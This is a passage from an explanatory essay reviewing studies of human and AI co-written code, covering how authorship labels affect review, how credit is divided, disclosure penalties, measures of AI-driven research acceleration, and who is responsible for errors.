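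Twelve of the 32 people said they used different criteria for labelled code. Those who trusted AI tended to check the code's style and consistency, while those who distrusted it checked the logic. One game developer explained that strangely complex code from a person probably has a reason behind it, but strange code from an AI immediately looks suspicious. A reviewer who wrongly assumes that a person wrote the code may therefore give it too much benefit of the doubt.

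The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used that prompt in their review. Some checked whether the code matched the prompt, and others read the prompt to understand the code. Knowing what code is meant to do is useful whether a person or an AI wrote it, so the label gave reviewers useful information besides the code's source.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, tested a less conspicuous message. They asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code, three of which had planted bugs. For two of the four pieces, chosen at random for each engineer, a note from the code's author disclosed the use of AI. The disclosure had no detectable effect on how many comments the engineers made or on their opinions of the author. The team did not report how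 many bugs the engineers found, and could not tell how many engineers had noticed the disclosure.

### Why the results differ

These results are compatible because the experiments gave reviewers different information and measured different things. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the information that an AI had written the code was true and useful, because the bugs were Copilot's own and some were of a kind that people rarely make. In one program, Copilot had written the expected answers to the examples into the code, which confused several participants. Someone who knew that an AI had written it might recognise this as a shortcut and stop looking for a hidden purpose.

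In the accept-or-reject experiment, the label did not indicate whether a revision was right, because the researchers controlled correctness separately. Khojah and colleagues spread their planted faults across labelled and unlabelled code. Both cases resemble the version of the attention model in which each part holds four defects. The label could make reviewers work harder without showing them where the errors were.

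Khojah and colleagues' participants would have missed few extra defects by shifting their attention for no reason. If the colleague in the attention model spent 60% longer on one of two equally faulty parts, they would miss 3.02 defects instead of 2.94. A mild suspicion of AI code therefore does little harm, even when mistaken.

The tasks also differed in how much extra effort could help. Tang and colleagues' participants had to make a program work and could run it as often as they liked within 20 minutes. Someone who only has to accept or reject one revision may decide quickly, and looking for a few more seconds may not change the decision.

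Experience with AI may matter too. Most of Tang and colleagues' participants had never used Copilot, and most of those who were not told that an AI was involved had not suspected it, whereas 97.8% of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code. People who already assume that AI may have helped with any piece of code learn less from a label. This may explain why one of Khojah and colleagues' interviewees decided that "it's all code" and reviewed everything with the same care.

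None of these experiments tested whether reviewers miss more errors in real mixed code when they do not know who wrote each line, which is the most important question for mixed work. To test this, researchers would need code in which they know the errors and the author of every line. They would tell one group of reviewers who wrote each line, withhold that information from another group, and count the errors each group missed. Khojah and colleagues came closest by labelling sections within a file, but their labels were false and they did not score the results.

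### When reviewers know the source and still relax

Reviewers who know the source may not stay alert. In many open-source projects, a coding agent opens the pull request, so reviewers can usually see where it came from. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these requests. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

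The team compared the first and second halves of each person's reviews and found that the share approving the request rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The rise was larger between people's first tenth of reviews (27.9% approved) and their last tenth (42.4%). Over the same span, the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. People whose approval rate rose sharply also tended to cut back most on comments.

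The team favors habituation as the explanation, meaning that people who have approved many requests without trouble gradually stop looking closely. They suspect growing workloads also contributed, because the median time from opening a request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

In the same projects, approval of human-written requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June while approval of agents' requests rose, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. The typical size of agents' requests barely changed, which makes easier work an unlikely explanation for the rise.

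But the agents may have improved. All four main agents in the study received updates in 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not measure how many defects the agents' code contained. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust better code would have kept inspecting it as closely, and so would not have written fewer comments. This argument is weak, because a reviewer who reads just as carefully but finds fewer problems will also write fewer comments.

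A better argument is that approvals rose with a reviewer's experience more than with the date. If better agents were the whole explanation, everyone's approvals should have risen at about the same time. But experience grows with time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Reviewers may also get better at instructing agents as they gain experience, which would improve the code they receive. Researchers could settle the question by planting known defects in agents' requests over several months and checking whether the same reviewers catch fewer of them.

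Comments are also an imperfect measure of scrutiny because some of them are instructions to an AI agent. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) analysed 33,596 requests made by agents, from the same data collection, AIDev, and found that 61% had no recorded review. Of the requests that were reviewed, 59% were reviewed only by AI systems, 10% only by people, and the rest by both. Of the comments people made, 28% were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed check. A fall in comments could therefore mean only that people gave fewer instructions.

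In projects with requests from both sources, 29% of agents' requests and 35% of people's had no review, so the 61% does not show that projects neglected agents' work in particular. The two groups differed more clearly in who reviewed them. Among reviewed requests in these projects, people alone reviewed 25% of those written by people but only 8% of those written by agents.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), an analysis of online discussions, some practitioners said they review AI code more deeply because they distrust it. Others said they receive far more code than they can read. One wrote that a team in this position must add an automated first check or "accept that human review becomes performative". If these accounts are right, telling reviewers the source could make them more careful at first, but the effect might fade as AI-generated requests accumulate.

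### What happened when other developers changed the code

Errors that reviewers miss can show up later, when someone else works on the code. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether code written with AI is harder for the next developer to change. Their experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

In the first phase, some participants added a feature to a Java web application with an AI assistant, and others did so without one. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned these solutions to new participants, who had to extend them without AI. The researchers measured how long this took, how much of the final code its tests covered and how productive the participants felt. They also used a program that scores code from 1 to 10, deducting points for characteristics that make it hard to understand.

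The second group of developers took about as long to extend AI-assisted code as to extend code written without AI, with results of similar quality. The researchers concluded that any benefit from the original developer's use of AI was small at most, and very uncertain. If the AI-assisted code had contained many more hidden errors or been much harder to understand, the second group should have needed more time.

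The experiment is useful here because it included real mixed work, which developers wrote together with AI assistants. Its result is consistent with the case where both sources are about equally faulty and reviewers gain little from knowing which is which. But the experiment measured how easily people could change the code, and gave them no planted errors to find. Participants also received only solutions that had met the first phase's requirements, so they never saw the worst failures.

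The first phase did not assign AI use at random either. Participants chose whether to use it, so differences between the developers who did and those who didn't could have hidden an effect of the AI. The experiment also took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Developers then typically accepted short suggestions or asked a chatbot for help, and probably understood more of the result than someone who submits an agent's work unread.

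### Where provenance could still help

Knowing which parts the model wrote could help the colleague reviewing the 400-line pull request in a way none of these studies measured. The model wrote both the function and its tests, so the same mistake about the task may appear in both, and the tests would then pass. A colleague who knows this will treat a passing test as weaker evidence and may write a new test from the original requirements.

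A vague label could have the opposite effect. Khojah and colleagues describe an earlier eye-tracking study in which reviewers who believed a machine had written a patch looked less at the code and more at the tests. If the 400-line request is labelled only "AI-assisted", the colleague may do the same and put more trust in tests that the model also wrote.

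## How is credit given when the contributions cannot be separated?

Suppose the developer's editing software had logged whether the developer or the AI wrote each line of the 400-line pull request, and the developer gave an honest account of everything else. A manager deciding whether to promote the developer would still have to choose how to divide the credit, because several reasonable methods would divide it differently based on the same facts.

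### One pull request, four ways to divide it

Say the finished request is worth 100 to the team. In the same time, the developer working alone would have produced something worth 40, perhaps a sound function that handles only the common cases. The model working alone would have produced something worth 30, because nobody would have corrected its misunderstandings.

One method credits each contributor with the value the team would lose without them. Without the developer, the value falls from 100 to 30, so the developer's contribution is 70. Without the model, it falls to 40, so the model's contribution is 60. These add up to 130, which is more than the request is worth. The developer and the model would have produced a total of 70 if they had worked separately. The other 30 exists only because they worked together, and this method credits all of it to each of them.

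The Shapley value avoids the double counting. Each contributor's credit is the value they add on joining, averaged over every order in which the contributors could join. The developer adds 40 when joining first and 70 when joining second, for an average of 55. The model adds 30 or 60, for an average of 45.

Counting lines gives a very different result. If the function has 120 lines and the tests have 280, the developer rewrote 40 lines (a third of the function) and the model wrote the other 360, or 90% of the total.

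| Method | Developer | Model | Useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value each would produce alone | 40 | 30 | Choosing between them if only one can do the job |
| Value lost without each | 70 | 60 | Deciding whether one of them is worth the cost |
| Shapley value | 55 | 45 | Dividing a fixed reward, such as a bonus |
| Lines written | 10 | 90 | Estimating how much generated code the team must maintain |

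None of these figures is the model's true share, and even the Shapley value depends on who else was available. Suppose the team also had a second model that was as good as the first but added nothing once the first was in use. The team could then lose either model without doing any worse. Under the Shapley value, the developer would get 60 and each model 20. The developer's credit would rise from 55 to 60, although the developer did nothing differently, because the model would be easier to replace.

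Three of the methods also need figures that aren't in a log, which records only what happened when the person and the AI worked together. Researchers can estimate these figures by experiment, but this is becoming harder. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had been measuring how long developers take on tasks when a random half must be done without AI. It reported in February that recruiting had become difficult because more developers did not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. If the developers who refuse are the ones who gain most from AI, the experiment will understate what AI contributes.

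### What people count as a contribution

People who assign credit informally do not seem to use any of these formulas. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) reviews studies in which people based credit on the type and amount of contribution and on how much initiative the AI had shown. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of image editing, cites research in which people also considered originality, effort and control.

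Credit may also depend a little on whether the contributor is a person or a machine. In the second postcard experiment by Draxler and colleagues, slightly more people credited the human ghostwriter than the AI that had supposedly done the same job. But participants only filled in an author field, and did not say how much credit each contributor deserved.

Researchers who study translation have more exact measures of what a person adds to a machine's draft. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) lists edit distance, which counts the changes between the draft and the final version, along with the time and mental effort of editing. These measures can differ widely. If the developer spent an hour checking the 280 lines of tests and found nothing to correct, the edit distance would be zero, even though the hour made the tests more trustworthy.

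A record of edits also doesn't show who influenced the goals of the work. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) proposes following the goals and requirements as they develop in conversation, instead of tracing who wrote each part of the result. For example, the model might suggest that the function should reject empty files, and the developer might agree and type the line. Someone reading a keystroke log would then credit the developer with a decision that started with the model. *When No One Owns the Judgment* summarises findings from this approach, which suggest that AI has limited influence on the overall direction but more on small decisions, and that users do not always notice. Zindulka and colleagues found that people also misremember whose ideas they used, so the manager can't settle the question by asking the developer.

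How much professional credit the developer should lose for taking the model's suggestion depends on what the credit is for, so even a full history of the conversation would not settle it. A programming teacher may deduct marks because the exercise was meant to test whether the student could think of the empty file. An employer may not care, as long as the developer recognised a good suggestion.

### The penalty for saying that AI helped

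People who admit to using AI can lose others' trust, whatever they contributed themselves. Schilke and Reimann, in *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), ran 13 experiments on tasks from data analysis to creative writing. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he or she had used AI for grading. Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed AI use, and investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed it.

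The penalty persisted when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, which suggests that evaluators did not carefully work out how much the person had done. Schilke and Reimann also argue that people who disclose AI use are trusted less than an AI that does the whole task, because shared authorship makes it unclear who was in charge. If that is right, mixed work is at a disadvantage compared with both purely human and purely AI-generated work.

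News readers react to labels similarly. The Darden School of Business' *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments with more than 4,000 participants, in which labelling a story "AI-generated" lowered trust by 7 to 14 percentage points. Trust fell for both true and false stories, so the label did not help readers tell them apart.

Schilke and Reimann found that people lose trust when they disclose their AI use, and lose more if someone else exposes it. That gives submitters a reason to disclose only if exposure is likely. If exposure loses them twice as much trust as disclosure, they lose less on average by keeping quiet whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. AI use would be hard for most readers and many detectors to identify if the submitter had edited the model's text.

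Two other research teams measured what people think of an AI user's ability and character. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) reported a "social evaluation penalty" for using AI, based partly on ratings of competence and laziness. According to Butler and colleagues, Gai, Hou and Tu (2025) studied code review at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. Almost all of the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. Gai and colleagues also found that the penalty depended on the engineer's gender, and warned that compulsory disclosure could harm groups already at a disadvantage.

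### No AI penalty at Microsoft, but a junior one

The Microsoft experiment by Butler and colleagues, discussed earlier, mainly tested this penalty. The 447 engineers saw each author's rank along with the AI disclosure. Two of the four authors were supposedly "Level 1" engineers, and two were much more senior "Principal" engineers. At each rank, one author disclosed AI use and the other stated that they had used none. The software shuffled the code among the authors, so differences in the code could not explain differences in the ratings.

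Disclosing AI use lowered the author's competence rating by 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. A junior job title lowered it by 0.18. Engineers also rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when a junior author had supposedly written it. But they were no less likely to recommend junior authors for a job, and they left about as many comments on their code.

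"No penalty" here means no large penalty, because the plausible range for the AI effect runs from a loss of 0.13 to a gain of 0.06. That range excludes a penalty as large as the one in the Chinese company, which Butler and colleagues convert to 0.28 on their scale, but includes one nearly three-quarters the size of the junior penalty.

Butler and colleagues' main explanation is that the penalty fades once AI use is normal. In the Chinese company, the penalty was 0.46 standard deviations among reviewers who had not adopted AI and 0.02 among those who had. Only 41% of that company's engineers had adopted it, compared with almost all of the Microsoft participants. If adopters and non-adopters at Microsoft judged as their counterparts in the Chinese company did, the average penalty would be about 0.03, or about 0.11 if engineers who used AI only occasionally are counted as non-adopters. The Microsoft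 experiment could easily have failed to detect a penalty of either size.

This explanation fits the two studies of code review but conflicts with Schilke and Reimann's results. The penalty they found was smaller among people who viewed technology favourably, but it did not disappear, and Reimann says that even frequent AI users trusted disclosers less. The results may differ because Schilke and Reimann measured trust, while Butler and colleagues measured opinions of competence and code. A client who hires a designer is partly paying for that designer's own work and may feel cheated by AI use, whereas a code reviewer mostly wants code that works.

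Butler and colleagues also suggest that reviewers are more forgiving when a person is in charge and uses AI as a tool. That could explain why, in an experiment from before LLMs, engineers rejected patches labelled as a machine's work more often than patches labelled as a person's, since the machine had supposedly worked alone. It doesn't explain the penalty that Schilke and Reimann found for people who used AI as an assistant.

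A simpler explanation for the missing penalty may be that many of the engineers never noticed the disclosure. The researchers did not ask whether they had. In optional written feedback, 28 of 238 responses about code labelled as AI-assisted mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 about the other code. Some engineers therefore noticed, but we don't know how many. If fewer than about 46% did, their penalty could have been as large as the Chinese one, and the average across all the engineers would still have been small enough to fit the results.

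The comparison between AI use and seniority has the same weakness. The author's job title, shown beside a name and photo, stayed at the top of the page as the engineer scrolled, while the AI disclosure was one sentence in a description. The junior title may have had more effect partly because it was easier to see. A repeat of the experiment could show both labels equally clearly and ask people at the end what they remembered.

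Bias from job titles also appears outside experiments. In over two million code reviews at Google, senior engineers had about 62% lower odds than junior engineers of meeting strong resistance from reviewers. Butler and colleagues estimate that bias in reviews of identical code could explain roughly a third of that gap, but they call this a rough calculation across two very different measures.

### When polished writing stops being informative

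Evaluators used to judge a person's ability and motivation partly by how well they wrote. A clear, tailored cover letter took skill and an evening's work, so strong applicants who wanted the job were more likely to send one. A model can now write a similar letter for anyone in a minute.

Suppose an employer receives 100 applications, half of them from strong candidates. Without LLMs, 40 strong and 10 weak candidates send a polished letter, so 80% of the polished letters come from strong candidates. With LLMs, 48 strong and 45 weak candidates send one, so the share falls to 52%, barely above the 50% among all applicants. The letters are better on average, but the employer has lost most of the information they used to provide about which candidates are strong.

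Candidates can't easily restore a cover letter's value as a signal of effort by being honest. In one of the situations Schilke and Reimann examined, evaluators trusted a job applicant less when the applicant admitted to writing the letter with AI. An applicant who did spend an evening on the letter has no simple way to prove it.

Recent evidence points to the same problem in scientific publishing. Baumann and colleagues tested AI reviewers, which gave higher scores to papers that an LLM had merely reworded, so they were still rewarding polish that was not evidence of better research. Sharma and colleagues found that LLM-assisted submissions to ICLR were more often weak, so a reviewer who took fluent prose as a sign of careful research would often have been wrong.

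Polished writing was never a fair test of research, because it also depends on how well a scientist writes in English. Good scientists who write in a second language gain if reviewers stop treating awkward sentences as a sign of weak work. But reviewers also lose a quick way to sort submissions, and may replace it with a worse one. Butler and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who knew little about a colleague's ability relied on rank. If good prose and tidy code no longer distinguish people, reviewers may give even more weight to titles, famous institutions and past reputation. None of the experiments above tested this.

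### What an AI laboratory's share of code measures

AI companies face the same credit problem when they describe their own research. They often report the share of code that AI writes, but that share depends on what they count. Google reports that AI generates, and engineers approve, 75% of its new code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) contrasts this with a survey in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025.

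Figures for AI's share of the work can differ even within one company. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, according to gentic.news. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's leaders put the share above 90% when they included scripts and experimental code, much of which a researcher might run once and throw away.

The AI share of the work also doesn't show how much total output has changed. Suppose a team wrote 100 lines a day before it had AI. The AI share is 90% whether the team now produces 800 lines a day, with AI writing 720 of them, or still produces 100, with AI writing 90.

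Anthropic has published the change in volume too. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The company itself called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated how much more research it might represent. His simplest model treats research output as a combination of code and everything else, such as reading, planning and discussing results:

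increase in researcher output = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI speeds up nothing else, eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times as much output (8^0.5). The result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for the other work.

The extra code may also be worth less per line. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If AI code at Anthropic is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the increase in code after adjusting for length is about 4.4 times, and Kwa's more detailed model gives roughly a doubling of researcher output. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa supposes such code might be worth 5–20% as much as ordinary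 code. His central estimate is that AI coding agents made researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

Making researchers more productive does not speed up progress by the same factor, because they also need computing power (compute) to test their ideas. Kwa uses another researcher's formula, in which progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and compute to the power of 0.45. With the same compute, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. This speedup is much smaller than the eightfold increase in code, and each step in the calculation depends on assumptions that other METR researchers dispute.

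Asking the researchers how much AI contributed is not an easy alternative, because their impressions can be unreliable. In a survey of 130 Anthropic employees in March 2026, the median estimate was that AI had multiplied their output by four. In METR's 2025 experiment, open-source developers with less AI experience than Anthropic's staff thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

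The amount of code produced has also been a poor measure of results outside AI laboratories. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which coding agents greatly increased the amount of code but not the amount of software the firms released.

### Measuring the pace of research directly

In late 2026, Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, concluded in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that its AI research process as a whole had not sped up significantly. AI was automating some components, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. AI can therefore write most of the code while people take part in most of the changes.

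A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quoted the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, as calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities. The two statements could both be true, despite seeming to conflict. The October report compared the pace of research with the past, while Kavukcuoglu's statement implies that the laboratory would be slower today without AI. If each advance is harder than the last, a laboratory could need AI's help just to keep up its old pace.

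METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic after its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and held about 15 interviews there. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main evidence, an index that combines scores on many tests. Anthropic's scores on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8.

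That estimate depends on the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

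AI writes most of the code at both companies, yet one reported no significant acceleration and the other appears to have doubled its pace. The assessments used different methods, so the real gap may be smaller, but a high share of AI-written code does not guarantee faster research.

METR also tentatively guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, but that figure depends on how credit is divided. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will want to buy more compute for their experiments. He calculates that AI's share falls below 50% once that extra compute is counted separately.

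AI's share of the credit can depend heavily on the method used to assign it. Suppose AI doubles researchers' productivity, the company doubles its research compute, and progress follows the formula that Kwa used. The pace of research then doubles. AI alone would have raised it by 46%, so AI could receive 46% of the credit for the gain. The extra compute alone would have raised it by 37%, which leaves 63% for AI. The Shapley value is the average of these two shares, about 55%. If the company bought the compute only because AI had made it worth buying, someone could reasonably credit AI with the whole gain.

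## Who answers for an error when nobody knows where it came from?

Suppose the 400-line pull request adds a function that imports card payments from files that shops upload. The tests pass, the colleague approves the request and the team merges it. Two weeks later, a shop uploads the same file twice, and the function charges 200 customers a second time because it doesn't check whether a payment has already been processed. Nobody can tell whether the model left that check out or the developer deleted it while rewriting a third of the function.

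Someone now has to explain the error, repair it, take the blame and pay for it, and these may be different people. The developer is the obvious person to ask for an explanation, but may only be able to say that the model wrote most of the code. Whoever is on call that night will probably make the repair, perhaps with a coding agent. A manager might blame the developer for submitting the code or the colleague for approving it. The customers will claim their money from the company, which in most legal systems is liable to outsiders for mistakes its employees make at work. The model's supplier is unlikely to share the cost. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites research showing that coding agents' terms of service consistently make the user legally responsible for the generated code.

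Neither refunding the customer nor repairing the function requires knowing where the error came from. Knowing matters more for explaining the error and assigning blame. The developer made a mistake either way, but it could have been deleting the check or failing to notice that the model never wrote one.

### Many hands

Philosophers named part of this difficulty long before language models existed. When many people in an organisation contribute to a result, it can be hard even in principle to say who is responsible for it, which Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls the problem of many hands. Blaming individuals may punish people who could not have prevented the harm, but blaming only the organisation treats its members as all equally guilty or all excused.

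Thompson thinks we can hold individuals responsible more often than people assume. His two tests are that the person's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and that they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The developer and the colleague both pass the first test, because either of them could have stopped the double charge.

The colleague might reply that another reviewer would have approved the request anyway. Thompson rejects this excuse because every reviewer could use it, and then nobody would be responsible. The developer might say they did not know what the model had written. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and a person is negligent if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if they did not foresee the exact one. Anyone who uses a model to write code should know that it sometimes omits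 a check, so the developer is partly responsible whether they or the model caused the error.

A heavy workload is a better excuse, but still only a partial one. One team in the online discussions that Baltes and colleagues analysed had six reviewers for 30 pull requests a day. A reviewer there can still refuse to approve code they haven't understood, but whoever set that pace shares the blame for errors that get through.

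Even after everyone has accepted their share of the blame, the individual faults may seem small compared with the harm. Thompson proposes making named people responsible for the design of the organisation. They would look for weaknesses in how it works and take the blame if they failed to correct them. At the developer's company, such a person might have noticed that nobody compared generated tests with the original requirements. Thompson wants these overseers to be independent and well informed, but admits that these aims conflict, since the people who know most about an organisation usually depend on it.

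### A gap in responsibility

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a different problem, in which nobody has enough control over a machine to deserve blame. It starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. A manufacturer gives the user control by specifying how a product behaves. If someone burns down their house while using a candle normally, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

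Machines that learn while in use break this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that learns which kinds of ground are easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator did not tell it to go there. The programmer wrote a sound learning method, but could not have predicted what the vehicle would learn on Mars. Matthias argued that nobody is to blame under traditional ideas of responsibility, and he expected such cases to become more common.

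The developer cannot predict what the model will produce, just as the vehicle's operator could not predict what the vehicle would do. But the developer can read the code before it runs, whereas the operator learned of the vehicle's decision too late. By checking the code, the developer regains the control that responsibility requires.

Matthias considers this remedy in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, where a human expert could verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He dismisses the idea because the software was meant for places without experts, and nobody would need it if an expert were always available. Programming teams, however, have experts and still want the model, as long as checking its code takes less time than writing it. When a proper check would take nearly as long as writing the code, people have a reason to skip it. If they do, they accept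 responsibility for code they control little better than the operator controlled the vehicle, although they could have checked it.

A small gap in responsibility remains even when people are careful. If the developer and the colleague had both checked the function thoroughly and still missed the error, it would be hard to justify blaming either. Matthias notes that society already absorbs the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, for example through insurance. The company could likewise absorb the cost of the 200 refunds.

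### Blame without control

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries more about blame falling on the wrong person than about nobody taking the blame. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the system and of the people who designed and managed it.

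Her first case is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed and then jammed, so cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. They had no direct gauge for the water level in one crucial part of the plant and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. Yet early headlines blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that only human failures had turned a minor incident into a major accident.

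Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the blame fell only on them and not on the people who had designed the control room, run the plant and regulated it.

The colleague who approved the pull request was in a similar position. The tests passed, but none of them imported the same file twice, so, like the full tank, they were reassuring without measuring what mattered. Unlike the operators, the developer faced no emergency and could have delayed the request, and so had more control. That difference shrinks if an employer requires staff to use AI and measures them by how much they produce. Some of the developers in Baltes and colleagues' sample complained of being forced to use it.

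### The rule that submitters own what they submit

Many software teams avoid these questions by holding submitters responsible for everything they submit, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Baltes and colleagues found wide support for this norm. One developer said, "It's not AI's code, it's my code." Another quoted their organisation's policy that it is "never acceptable to shift responsibility to AI."

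GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* takes a similar position, but it holds developers responsible for code once they commit it and whoever clicks "Merge" accountable for what ships. In the example, the developer committed the code and the colleague may have merged it, so a team that adopts both principles still has to decide how to divide the blame. GitHub sells Copilot, so it benefits if people accept that responsibility lies with Copilot's users.

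The rule's main advantage is that nobody has to prove where an error came from. Reading the code, asking the developer and running a detector are all unreliable ways to find out, and the company needs none of them to decide who must deal with the double charge. The rule also stops a submitter from partly blaming a model, which can't pay a refund or lose a job.

It also gives the checking to the person who can usually do it fastest. Suppose the developer, who knows what the function is for, needs 30 minutes to check it properly. The colleague might need an hour, because they must first work out its purpose.

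But the rule can't ensure that developers understand the code they accept responsibility for. One reviewer in Baltes and colleagues' sample asked the developers who submitted a pull request whether they knew what their code did. They did not, and the reviewer rejected the pull request. The developers had been responsible for the code all along, but only the reviewer's question revealed that they didn't understand it.

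Supporters can reply that people will learn to check their work if they suffer when it fails. How well this works depends on how much they suffer. Say one unchecked request in 50 causes a serious failure, and each failure takes up ten hours of its author's time in repairs and embarrassment and 100 hours of the company's time in all. Skipping a 30-minute check then loses the author an average of 12 minutes per request and the company two hours. The check is well worth making for the company, but an author who thinks only of their own time will skip it. A stranger who submits code to an open-source project has even less to lose, since they can walk away.

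Reviewers then have to do the checks that submitters skip. In Baltes and colleagues' forums, some said they felt like the first person ever to look at the code. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had offered rewards for reports of security flaws, but shut the programme down after AI-generated reports took up their time without identifying any real flaws. The people who sent those reports were responsible for them under any version of the rule, but the maintainers still had to check them.

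Teams can shift some of that burden back to submitters. Developers in the same discussions described refusing requests of 500 lines or more, making submitters review their own code first, and having them walk a colleague through it. These measures work because, unlike a statement of ownership alone, they make the submitter do something before a reviewer spends time on the request.

The rule can also end an inquiry too early. If the company blames the developer and stops there, it may never learn whether it should change the model's instructions, train its developers or require tests from an independent source. Thompson criticises the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks for the opposite omission. It refused to assign individual responsibility, which he thinks made its analysis a poor guide for later decision makers.

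Under the rule, a team can hold the submitter responsible and still investigate what caused the error. But developers have little reason to admit that they accepted a model's code unread if the team will use the admission to decide their punishment. A team that wants honest answers may have to keep the investigation separate from decisions about punishment.

### What reviewers want from an owner

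A survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries by Rahman and colleagues suggests that reviewers want more than a name. Respondents answered matching questions about pull requests written by humans and ones written mostly by AI. About twice as many would pause a review over unclear ownership when AI had written the code. Their technical reasons for pausing hardly changed. For example, 46.9% would pause a review over missing or weak tests in AI-written requests, compared with 47.7% for human-written ones. The extra concern about ownership was therefore not just part of a general reluctance to review AI's code.

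Reviewers also seemed to expect less from a person who had prompted an AI than from an author. To check complicated logic, 70.9% would ask the author of a human-written request for clarification, but only 50.0% would ask the prompter of an AI-written one. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the prompter is only a partial substitute for an author, because reviewers can hold the prompter responsible but may not get an explanation. If time ran out while part of a request was still uncertain, 43.9% would block an AI-written request, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

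They worry that projects will accumulate what they call understanding and ownership debt, meaning code that works but nobody can explain or take responsibility for changing. The importing function could be an example even if it had never charged anyone twice. The survey did not measure whether AI-written code creates more of this debt. It recorded what people said they would do, and people may describe themselves as stricter than they are. In practice, reviewers of agents' requests approved more of them as they gained experience.

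Much of the difficulty seems to go away when someone the reviewer trusts takes responsibility for the AI's output. In another survey by Rahman and colleagues, 24.6% of answers about communication during review described no change, similar standards, or efficient discussion when such a person also supplied the context and tests. That helps colleagues who know each other, but not a maintainer who receives code from a stranger.

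Code authors and reviewers are also accountable to each other. Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025), in *Accountability in Code Review*, interviewed 16 software engineers about why they felt accountable for the quality of their code. The engineers mentioned personal standards, professional integrity, pride and reputation. The researchers then ran four focus groups of five or six people, who reviewed code together for an hour, then used an LLM as the reviewer for another hour.

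When people reviewed each other's code, the group came to share the responsibility that had been the author's. This did not happen when an LLM did the review. Alami and colleagues concluded that "one cannot be accountable to an LLM", since there is nobody whose good opinion the author could lose. A later study, *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami et al., 2025), found that engineers who received an LLM's review still felt accountable to their own standards, but not to their team.

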